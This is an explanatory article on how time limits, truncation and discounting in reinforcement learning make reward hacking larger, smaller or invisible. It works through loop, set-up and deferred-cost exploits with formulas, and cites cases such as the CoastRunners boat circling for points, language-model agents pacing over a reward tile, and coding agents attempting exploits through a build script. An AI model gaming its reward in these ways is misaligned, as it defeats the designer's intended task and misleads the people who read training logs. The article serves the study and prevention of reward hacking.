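# How episode length and truncation hide or expose reward hacking in reinforcement learning

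## Episodes, time limits and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment (the joints of a robot, the screen of a video game, the text of a coding problem), takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Most training happens in episodes, which are separate attempts at the task. Each episode starts from a fresh state and ends when an event in the task ends it or a time limit runs out. Engineers often choose the time limit for practical reasons, but because reward accumulates over an episode, the limit also affects how much reward an agent can earn from a flaw in the reward, and how much of the flaw shows up in the training logs.

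### Reward, return and value

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game. The paper defines the system's policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In that system, as in most recent ones, the function is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

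A single reward is a poor guide to the latest action, because it may be the result of many earlier ones. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step $t$ as an infinite sum:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R_{t+1+i}$$

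Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the third by $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps late counts for about 37% of an immediate one; at $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for less than 0.003%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that bounded rewards and a $\gamma$ below 1 guarantee that the infinite sum is finite.

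When an episode has a maximum length $T$, the sum stops there:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i} R_{t+1+i}$$

With a time limit, $\gamma$ can safely equal 1 because a finite number of bounded rewards has a finite sum, although Pardo and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly keep it lower. The two formulas define different objectives, since the infinite sum includes everything that follows from an action, however late, while the limited sum leaves out anything that happens after step $T$, even a disaster.

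The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The agent must estimate this function from experience. Many algorithms then use the estimate in place of rewards they have not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping.

### Why training stops and starts again

Standard methods assume that the environment can be returned to a starting state before each trial. Typical implementations run thousands or millions of trials, according to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), and common set-ups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or after a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but when a real robot is learning to close a door, somebody has to open the door again between attempts. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare, both standard algorithms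 and algorithms designed to work without resets performed poorly and often got stuck in one part of the environment.

Some of those dead ends are permanent. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reposition objects on a table, where any object that fell off the edge was permanently out of reach. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets but stayed at zero for agents with them. Adding a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach brought the figure back to zero for the agents without resets, so the failures came from irreversibility and not from the difficulty of working near an edge. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an unrecoverable state, an agent has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps and less than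 a 0.01% chance of avoiding one for 10,000. A reset starts the count again and undoes any damage the agent did, which helps the agent learn but makes the damage harder to detect.

Restarts also vary the agent's experience. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a target, and a new target appears each time the cube reaches one. They trained the agent in episodes of only 50 steps, usually enough for one target, so that it met many different situations, and then tested it for 1,000 steps. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from the maintainers of a standard library of training environments, mentions two more practical reasons for time limits: the need to stop an agent "from wandering in circles forever" and the convenience of processing attempts in batches.

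Long episodes can also delay training updates, but a system can train on pieces of an episode without cutting the episode short. A training game of Dota 2 could take two hours to run, so a system that waited for whole games played with its latest parameters could have made only one update every two hours. An early version did collect whole games before sending them on, and Berner and colleagues found that updates computed from the resulting stale data were often "useless or destructive". Their final system sent data every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, while the game continued.

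The same pressure exists in language model training. A rollout, one complete or truncated attempt collected for training, can be a single long answer. Its length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. *BatchGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating text in bulk, reports that rollouts take 60–80% of training time. It also found that the last few answers, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30–80% of the rollout time while much of the hardware sat idle. A token limit removes this delay by cutting long answers short, regardless of what the rest of them would have contained.

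### Termination and truncation

An episode can end by termination or truncation, which look alike in a log. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Handling Time Limits* reserves "termination" for endings defined by the task, such as success, failure or a robot falling over. No reward can follow, so the value of the final state is zero. Truncation ends an episode for a reason outside the task, usually a time limit. The episode could have continued, so rewards that were never observed could have followed its last state.

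Before version 0.26, Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation, and many users treated the two as identical. When the maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly.

The Farama Foundation counts the expiry of a time limit as termination rather than truncation when the limit is built into the task, and recommends that the agent's input then include the time remaining. For example, the rules of football set the length of a match, and a team that is ahead should play differently with two minutes left than with an hour left. Whether the learner should bootstrap at the cut-off also depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

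### Four meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for at least four quantities, so a sentence like "we trained with a longer horizon" can refer to almost any of them.

"Horizon" can mean the time limit $T$, the number of steps, tokens, turns or seconds after which an episode stops. It has this meaning in "finite-horizon problem", a task that lasts a fixed number of steps.

The discount factor also sets a horizon, of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This is the sum of all the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step forever has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the effective horizon and notes that it plays much the same part in performance bounds as a fixed episode length. Rewards beyond this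 horizon still count, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 steps. In the Dota 2 system, the horizon was 180 seconds of play, in games of about 45 minutes. When Berner and colleagues resumed training with a longer horizon, the agent won more often, up to the longest settings they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count toward training a given action. In ordinary training it runs to the end of the episode, so it is easy to confuse with the time limit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening it, in the extreme case to the current step alone. Rewards past the horizon then have no direct weight, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually.

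The evaluation horizon is how long the tester lets a trained policy run. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scores models that play Atari video games over a fixed 30-second window, and restarts the game immediately if the player loses early. Without that rule, a small instruction about survival in the prompt could change both the length of the run and its score.

One experiment by Pardo and colleagues shows how far apart the four can be. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, with these settings:

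| Quantity | The hopping robot |
|---|---|
| Time limit | 300 steps |
| Reach of the discount factor ($\gamma = 0.99$) | about 100 steps |
| Optimization horizon | the rest of the episode for the standard agent; no fixed end for an agent that bootstrapped past the cut-off |
| Evaluation horizon | up to 1,000,000 steps, about two hours of hopping |

The agent that bootstrapped past the cut-off clearly outperformed the standard one in the million-step test. It learned to hop for the full million steps even though its training episodes lasted only 200, so a short time limit does not by itself produce a short-sighted policy.

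### Reward hacking

The reward is a measurement, and it can fail to match what the designer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" when an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. We can call the behaviour itself an exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define hacking using a proxy reward, which training optimizes, and a true reward, which expresses the real aim. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if a higher expected proxy return can never mean a lower expected true return. They prove that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and so useless for training.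 Some room for hacking is therefore normal, but how much reward a given exploit earns depends on the training conditions.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to the reward for hitting targets, which made circling the optimal policy.

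In a game like that, only a person watching the boat can see the gap between the score and the intended behavior. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured this gap in small grid-based tasks that record both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which tracks the designer's intention. In their Boat Race task, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. After reinforcement learning, language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over a single tile. Their observed reward settled at about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for an agent that completes laps.

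Çağatan and Zhao capped episodes at 50 steps to save computation. They tested GPT-5-mini without further training, and in one episode that they trace step by step, it fell into a similar loop only after step 36. A cap of 35 steps would have hidden that loop.

Exploits differ in when they pay. Three labels are useful for this, though they are descriptive working names and not established categories:

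- A repeating exploit pays again and again for as long as the episode lasts, as circling in the lagoon does.
- A set-up exploit needs several preparatory steps before it pays, as in a gridworld built by Farquhar and colleagues where the agent first blocks a camera with one box and can then collect the reward for two boxes instead of one.
- A deferred-cost exploit pays now and does its damage later, possibly after the cut-off.

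Pardo and colleagues also trained a time-aware agent to control the hopping robot, with the remaining time included in its input. It learned to throw itself forward just before step 300. The leap gained distance, and the robot would have fallen only after the episode ended. This is the right solution if the designer wants the greatest distance in 300 steps, but an exploit if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping.

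Anyone who sets or audits a time limit therefore needs to know whether the cut-off makes an exploit look larger or smaller than it is, and whether it changes which exploit the agent learns.

Atari games show the two effects separately, though in ordinary play rather than exploits. Some studies cap these games at 5 minutes and others at 30. In easy games, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the score grows in proportion to the time allowed, so the longer cap gives a score six times as high for the same skill. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, the limit changes the best strategy. *Atari-5* (2022) explains that a short limit forces the agent to take risks and score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive. An auditor who knows both limits can calculate a correction for a sixfold difference in score. That does not work for an exploit that becomes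 worthwhile only under a longer limit, because the agent may never have learned it and it may not appear in the logs.

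## Calculating what an exploit earns at each episode length

In a simple example task, an agent can earn reward in two ways. Honest play earns 10 once, at step 20, and the episode then ends. A repeating exploit, or loop, takes ten steps to reach, then earns 0.5 on every step and never finishes the task. We can use these numbers to calculate, before any training, which time limits make the loop earn more than honest play.

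### The break-even limit

Leave discounting aside at first, so that $\gamma = 1$. Under a time limit $T$ of at least 10 steps, the loop pays on steps 11 to $T$, and its return is

$$G_{\text{loop}}(T) = 0.5\,(T - 10)$$

Honest play returns 10 whenever $T$ is at least 20. The two returns are equal when $0.5\,(T-10) = 10$, which gives $T = 30$.

| Time limit | Loop's return | Honest return | Loop as a multiple of honest play | Loop's reward per step |
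|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 45 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 10 | 49.5 | 0.495 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. With 25-step episodes, the loop earns less than finishing, so an engineer would call it harmless. At 30 steps it would look marginal, and at 1,000 steps it earns almost fifty times the score for finishing.

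Shortening the limit helps only down to 20 steps. Below that, the episode ends before honest play earns its reward, but the loop starts earning at step 11. At $T = 15$, the loop returns 2.5 and honest play returns 0. Honest play earns more only for limits from 20 to 29 steps, so cutting the limit from 100 to 15 still leaves the exploit with the higher return.

The same algebra covers any exploit that takes $s$ steps to reach and then pays $p$ per step. Against an honest reward of $H$, paid once, it breaks even at

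$$T^{*} = s + \frac{H}{p}$$

provided that the honest reward arrives by then. Doubling the honest reward to 20 moves the break-even limit in the example from 30 to 50 steps. No finite reward for finishing removes it altogether. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove the general version: if one policy has a higher long-run average reward than another, there is some length beyond which its total is always larger. The loop's long-run average is 0.5 per step. Honest play's is 0, since nothing follows its single payment. The proof guarantees that a break-even length exists without giving it, so one still has to do the sum.

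When honest play also earns reward on every step, as walking does for a simulated robot, a longer limit can favor honest play over the exploit. Suppose honest play needs 30 steps to get going and then earns 0.6 per step. The loop is ahead until $T = 130$, where both have earned 60, and behind after that.

### The boat race

The historical example of a repeating exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in an OpenAI post on 21 December 2016. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the agent earned more by circling than it would have by completing the course normally.

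The agent's 20% lead over human players is based on total score per episode, and the post does not say how long the episodes were. If the agent's score grew steadily, a time limit about a sixth shorter would have eliminated the lead, assuming the humans could still finish their races in time. A limit twice as long would have raised the agent's score to at least 2.4 times theirs. The 20% figure therefore depends on both the size of the flaw and the length of the episode, and the post alone is not enough to separate them.

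DeepMind classifies the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which an agent receives on the way to the outcome the designer cares about. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they equal the change in some measure of progress. An agent that returns to where it started then gains nothing overall. If the boat's reward had been the change in its distance along the course, it would have earned a total of zero for each circle of the lagoon.

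### Totals and rates

A repeating exploit has two numbers of its own, and the episode total blends them with the time limit. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, give the relation for a policy that runs for $\tau$ steps:

$$\text{expected total reward} \approx \text{gain} \times \tau + \text{bias}$$

The gain is the long-run average reward per step, and the bias is the reward the policy collects or misses before it settles into its long-run behavior. Total reward plotted against $\tau$ is a line with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept. The loop has a gain of 0.5 and a bias of −5, because its first ten steps earn no reward. A task that ends has a gain of 0, and its bias is the whole reward, here 10. The two lines cross at $\tau = 30$. If a loop gives reward in bursts, as the boat's three targets did, the actual total fluctuates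 around its line.

This is why reward per step describes a repeating exploit better than the episode total. When the limit rises from 25 to 1,000 steps, the loop's total grows 66-fold, while its reward per step rises from 0.30 to 0.495. The rise in reward per step is due entirely to the ten-step lead-in. An auditor who has the reward for each step can exclude the lead-in and get 0.5 from a single episode of any length past step 10.

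The rate does not predict what the agent will learn, though. Honest play earns 10 in 20 steps, which is also 0.5 per step. A dashboard that divided each episode's reward by its length would show honest play slightly ahead of the loop at every limit from 20 steps up. Yet at the 1,000-step limit, ordinary training on totals would strongly favour the loop. Engineers can use the total to see which behaviour training favours and the rate to judge how bad the flaw is.

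Training on the average reward per step can also be exploited. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models solved mathematics problems and a process reward model judged each step of the solution. When the method divided step rewards by the number of steps, the language models learned to put a whole solution into a single step, for a perfect score of 1 out of 1. When another formula gave a bonus for the share of steps judged correct, they split simple operations into many trivial steps.

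### Rewards that do not grow with the limit

When a reward is summed over steps, a loop's return can grow with $T$, a problem that designers of language-model training encountered from 2024 onward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could earn an excessive return by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes how this appears in training curves, with reward rising fast as the text turns repetitive and accuracy falls.

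*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking to summing the rewards for future steps, because the range of possible values widens as the number of steps grows. The paper replaces the sum with the minimum, so the lowest-scoring step sets the value and extra high-scoring steps add nothing. Training on process rewards alone collapsed early with the sum, but with the minimum it reached reasoning performance comparable to training on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

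Scoring an episode by its maximum reward works when the designer wants one extreme event. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent had to find dangerous situations for a mobile robot. It learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly and collect the reward for each. Ending such episodes early reduced the problem, but scoring only the riskiest moment eliminated it in the test runs. In the worked example, the maximum is 0.5 for the loop and 10 for honest play at any limit of 20 steps or more.

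A third remedy is to pay for changes in progress, as a potential-based reward does. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, compare this with paying for the current level of progress at every step. Their agents look at a series of images, store evidence and eventually give an answer, and a verifier tracks what share of the subgoals they have met. Imagine an agent that meets every subgoal except the final answer on its first step and then sits there until the limit, while another progresses evenly and finishes on the last step. If the answer makes up a share $\alpha$ of the total, paying for the level gives

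$$\text{sitting: } T(1-\alpha) \qquad\qquad \text{finishing: } \frac{T+1}{2}$$

When a task has four equal subgoals and the reward at each step is the current level of progress, an agent that sits at 0.75 for 32 actions earns 24, while one that progresses evenly and finishes on the last action earns 16.5. Sitting earns more whenever $T > 1/(1-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the task left unfinished. The threshold is 2 here, and the gap grows linearly with $T$. Rewarding changes in progress instead gives the finisher 1 and the sitter at most 0.75, however long the episode. It also limits the effect of verifier errors. If the verifier's estimate of progress can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the error in the return can reach $T\varepsilon$ when the reward is the level, but no more than $2\varepsilon$ when it is the change.

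Agents trained with a reward for changes in progress fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks, compared with 22.6% for agents rewarded for their level of progress and 23.8% for agents with no progress reward. All of them had the same episode limit, so the comparison supports the claim that rewarding held progress does harm, but it does not test the predicted growth with $T$.

### Adding a discount factor

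With discounting, a reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma^{k-1}$, and the two returns become

$$G_{\text{honest}} = 10\,\gamma^{19} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{loop}}(T) = 0.5\,\frac{\gamma^{10} - \gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 25$, the loop returns about 1.38 and honest play about 1.35. Without discounting, the loop returned 7.5 and honest play 10. Discounting puts the loop ahead because its rewards begin nine steps before the honest reward, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ nine steps of discounting reduce a reward's weight by more than 60%. With a 25-step limit, the loop returns more than honest play for every $\gamma$ below about 0.906. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the break-even limit is still close to 30 steps.

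Now take the time limit away. (A learner that bootstraps past the cut-off values the loop in roughly this way even when the limit is there.) The term $\gamma^T$ vanishes, and the loop earns more than honest play whenever

$$\gamma^{9}(1-\gamma) < 0.05$$

The left side peaks at about 0.039, when $\gamma = 0.9$. The loop therefore earns more than honest play at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and its lead is smallest, at 29%, when $\gamma = 0.9$. A time limit of 25 steps made honest play the better choice, but no discount factor can do that without a time limit.

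People often treat the two as interchangeable, on the grounds that both make the agent care less about the distant future. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain what discounting does correspond to. It gives the same expected return as an undiscounted task that ends at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step whatever the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.96$ such a task lasts 25 steps on average, so it looks like a natural match for a fixed limit of 25:

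| | Loop | Honest play |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 25 steps, no discounting | 7.5 | 10 |
| No limit, $\gamma = 0.96$ | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Random endings reverse the ranking of honest play and the loop. Only 46% of episodes last until step 20, when honest play collects its reward, while 36% of all episodes run past step 25, which lets the loop keep earning. Under the fixed limit, every episode reaches step 20 and none runs past step 25.

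Raising or lowering $\gamma$ does not consistently favor honest play either. If the honest reward is raised from 10 to 15 and the task has no time limit, honest play earns more for $\gamma$ between about 0.84 and 0.94, and the loop earns more outside that range. The loop does better at low values because its rewards start earlier, and at high values because they never stop. Such switches are normal. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Smallwood that the discount factors in a finite task divide into a finite number of intervals, and the best policy can differ from one interval to the next.

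A window that moves along with the agent can make it postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a task in which the agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next plans at every step to wait one more, so it earns nothing. An agent with an ordinary discount factor waits a while and then takes the reward. So does an agent with a fixed final step, because it earns nothing if it hasn't taken the reward by then.

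### Costs that arrive after the cut-off

An exploit with a delayed penalty needs a different calculation. Suppose a task has no natural end, and an action in it gains 5 immediately and loses 20 forty steps later. An agent that takes the action on step 1 receives the penalty on step 41. If the time limit is 40 steps or fewer, the episode ends before the penalty and the return is +5. If the limit is 41 or more, the return is −15.

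Discounting has a softer version of the same effect. With no limit and $\gamma = 0.96$, the value at the moment of choice is

$$5 - 20 \times 0.96^{40} \approx +1.1$$

so the agent learns to take the action even though it sees the whole cost. The break-even discount factor is about 0.966, and at 0.99 the value is −8.4. This case is awkward for an auditor in its own way. Training logs usually add up raw rewards, so they would show −15 for behaviour that the training objective scores as a small gain. Under a short time limit the logs and the objective agree, and both are wrong.

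Lengthening the limit does not get rid of the exploit, because the agent need not act on step 1. With $T = 100$, an agent that takes the action during the first 60 steps pays the cost, while one that takes it during the last 40 does not. If the agent cannot tell how much time is left and takes the action once, at a random step, the average return is

$$5 - 20 \times \frac{T-40}{T}$$

for limits above 40. That is +1 at $T = 50$ and turns negative only past about 53 steps, so a limit somewhat longer than the delay can still teach the wrong lesson. By $T = 100$ the average is −7, and such an agent would learn to leave the action alone. An agent that does know the time can take it in the last 40 steps of every episode, however long the episode is.

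Pardo and colleagues reduce this to a two-state example they call the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump it is stuck in a trap, where it gets a reward of −1 on every remaining step. Jumping on the final step returns +1, one step earlier returns 0, and two steps earlier returns −1. The best policy under any fixed limit is to wait and jump on the final step. Like the hopping robot's final leap, this is an exploit only if the limit was added for convenience in training.

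### Exploits that need preparation

In the same task, where honest play earns 10 at step 20, a set-up exploit might need 35 preparatory steps and then earn 40 once, on step 36. It earns nothing if the episode limit is 35 steps or fewer, but with a higher limit it earns 40, four times the honest reward. Its total doesn't grow after step 36, so unlike the loop, it looks equally bad at 100 steps and at 1,000.

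Under a limit of 35 steps, the exploit never earns any reward, so training never reinforces it and the logs contain no sign of the flaw in the reward. If somebody later raises the limit to 50, the agent can exploit the flaw. Discounting can also remove the incentive to use the exploit. Below $\gamma \approx 0.917$, discounting over the sixteen extra steps outweighs the fourfold reward, but the agent can still stumble on the exploit and leave a record of it in the logs.

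Farquhar and colleagues tested how the amount of preparation an exploit needs affects the horizon at which it appears. In their gridworld, the agent blocks a camera with boxes to collect extra reward. They changed the optimization horizon (how many future steps count towards training an action) and kept the episode length fixed. In one version they made the boxes semi-translucent, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer they could make the horizon before hacking appeared. They add that in practice nobody knows how complicated the hack will be, so the designer has to guess conservatively. Enlarging the grid also made the exploit take more steps, but it lengthened the intended task too.

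*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take language-model agents several hours, found exploit attempts that needed 30 to 40 steps or more, including an attack through a build script, so a 25-step limit would have excluded them. Yet the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. A token budget tight enough to stop them would have stopped the honest solutions first. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 audited tasks, although none of the attempts earned reward.

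### Choosing one limit against all three

The table shows what the examples earn under four time limits, with no discounting. The deferred-cost column covers a separate task, in which not taking the action earns 0, and assumes that the agent takes the action on step 1.

| Time limit | Honest play | Loop | Set-up exploit | Deferred-cost exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | +5 |
| 25 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | +5 |
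| 40 | 10 | 15 | 40 | +5 |
| 100 | 10 | 45 | 40 | −15 |

A limit of 25 steps makes the loop earn less than honest play and removes the set-up exploit, but it creates the deferred-cost exploit by ending the episode before the penalty arrives. At 100 steps, the deferred-cost action no longer raises total reward, at least early in the episode, but the other two exploits earn several times as much as honest play. At 40 steps, all three exploits raise total reward. With these numbers, no limit prevents all three, because the loop earns less than honest play only from 20 to 29 steps, while an episode must last at least 41 steps to include the deferred-cost action's penalty. An engineer worried about both the loop and the deferred-cost action has to change the reward, or at least use different limits for training and testing.

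## Deciding whether the time limit is part of the task

Besides the episode length, designers also choose how the learning algorithm treats the time after the cut-off, often in a single line of code. The algorithm can treat the episode as if nothing more would have happened, or as if it would have continued. Even if the time limit stays the same, this choice can determine whether an agent learns an exploit.

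Pardo and colleagues argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as part of its input, which makes it a time-aware agent. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner should estimate and count the reward that would have followed the cut-off, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. Standard practice in 2018 was to leave the remaining time out of the agent's input and treat the cut-off as a real ending.

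*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on the library of training environments, describes a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, the agent should drive exactly that many laps, and it does not matter if the car would hit a wall just past the line. If it counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which gives up some reward within the race but makes the last stretch safer. Either policy can be sensible, depending on what happens when the trained policy reaches step $T$ outside training. The limit is part of the task if everything really stops there, but not if, say, a robot is still standing on a factory floor.

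### The two update targets

Many algorithms learn the value function one step at a time. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the learner calculates a target $y$ and shifts its estimate for $s$ towards it. For a limit that belongs to the task, Pardo and colleagues give the target as

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

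Here $\hat v$ is the learner's estimate, and its second argument is the number of steps left after the move. The same position can therefore have one value with 200 steps left and another with 10. For a limit that is only a convenience, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

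The clock has disappeared from the estimate, and so has the special treatment of step $T$.

The standard learner dropped all future reward at the time limit but kept no record of the time. Suppose the agent passes through the same state at step 50 and at the final step. The target from the first visit includes future reward and the target from the second does not, but nothing in the agent's input explains the difference, so the estimate settles at some average of the two. Pardo and colleagues use the term state-aliasing for this problem, where states that differ in an important way look identical to the agent.

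To such an agent, the cut-off looks like a random hazard. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode, the episode appears to have a $1/T$ chance of ending there on any given step, but this chance disappears if the agent always leaves at once. The apparent chance of the episode ending in a given state therefore changes with the policy, even though the environment stays the same.

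This can hurt a learner more as it improves. Pardo and colleagues compared time-aware and standard agents on 19 simulated control tasks, training both with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). At $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard agent often kept pace at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to better agents surviving to the time limit more often, and so receiving more of the contradictory targets. With no discounting, the standard agent often diverged drastically. In a pole-balancing task lasting up to 1,000 steps, the time-aware agent's estimates correctly fell as time ran out, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant estimate.

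Replaying old data makes the problem worse. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, but a stored time-out depends on where an earlier policy was when time ran out. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, a standard learner did much worse as its buffer grew. When Pardo and colleagues changed only how the learner handled the cut-off, so that it bootstrapped from the estimated value of the state it had reached, it learned far faster and buffer size hardly mattered.

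### Agents that can see the clock

In the Last Moment problem, a jump gives a reward of 1 and then −1 on every remaining step, so a time-aware agent learns to jump on the last step. An agent without a clock cannot learn this for any limit above one step, and its best policy is never to jump. Never jumping is also optimal if the episode has no real end, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a jump is then worth $1 - 99 = -98$. The agent without a clock therefore does what an engineer who wants no jumping intends, but only because it cannot exploit the time limit.

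In the Two-Goal Gridworld, estimated values spread to cells where they are wrong. Reaching one corner of the grid gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, but staying put has none. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends at a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained the agent by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each cell.

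The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it can get there and otherwise stays put. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too little time, and pays for the useless moves. For cells that are not next to a goal, Pardo and colleagues derive the value it learns:

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

One move in three ends the episode, and after the other two the learner adds its estimate for the best neighbouring cell. The value next to the 50-point goal is 49. Moving back along the route, the formula gives about 31, then 20, then 12. That last cell is four moves from the goal, so no three-step episode starting there can reach it, and the correct value is 0. Learners that use complete observed returns avoid this error because they don't use estimates from neighbouring cells, though they would still fail the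 Last Moment problem without a clock.

An agent that can observe the remaining time can also learn when a risk is worth taking. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem, a driver must reach an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in the queue advances the car with 50% probability. Overtaking advances it with 80% probability but carries a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. One slot from the exit with a single step left, overtaking is better. With unlimited time, staying in the queue is better because the driver eventually reaches the exit, while repeated overtaking from that last slot ends in a crash about one time in nine. The time-aware agent learned to switch between the two actions according to its distance from the exit and the remaining time. Standard agents learned fixed mixtures of the two, which varied between training runs.

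The hopping robot's dive at the end of its 300 steps has the same cause. During most of the episode, staying upright is valuable because it allows more hops. With one step left, no more hops can follow, so the agent gives up its balance for a little extra distance. The robot finishes close to 0.7 metres, the height that counts as a fall in this task. These last few steps are a small part of a 300-step average, so anyone auditing a time-aware agent should look at them separately.

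Without a clock or discounting, the hopping robot instead actively held its position and collected the bonus that the task gives on every step for staying alive. This is a repeating exploit. Undiscounted values differ enormously between the start and end of an episode, so an agent that can't tell the two apart estimates them very poorly, and the survival bonus is the part of the reward it can secure with the least skill.

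An agent can also stand still because of its reward, so this behavior does not prove that the code mishandles the time limit. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it could not easily discover walking.

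### Learners that count what comes after the cut-off

Partial-episode bootstrapping rests on splitting a state's value in two at the time limit:

$$\text{value now} = \text{expected return up to the cut-off} \;+\; \gamma^{\,n} \times \text{expected value of the state at the cut-off}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps left before the cut-off. A standard learner drops the second part.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent that included estimated future rewards when the time limit cut an episode short learned to always head for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. It learned this from three-step episodes, many of which ended before it reached a goal. The standard agent learned to head for the nearest goal, which is wrong under both readings of the task. With only three steps, it sometimes set off for a goal it could not reach in time, and with unlimited time, it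 would pass up the 50-point goal whenever the other was closer.

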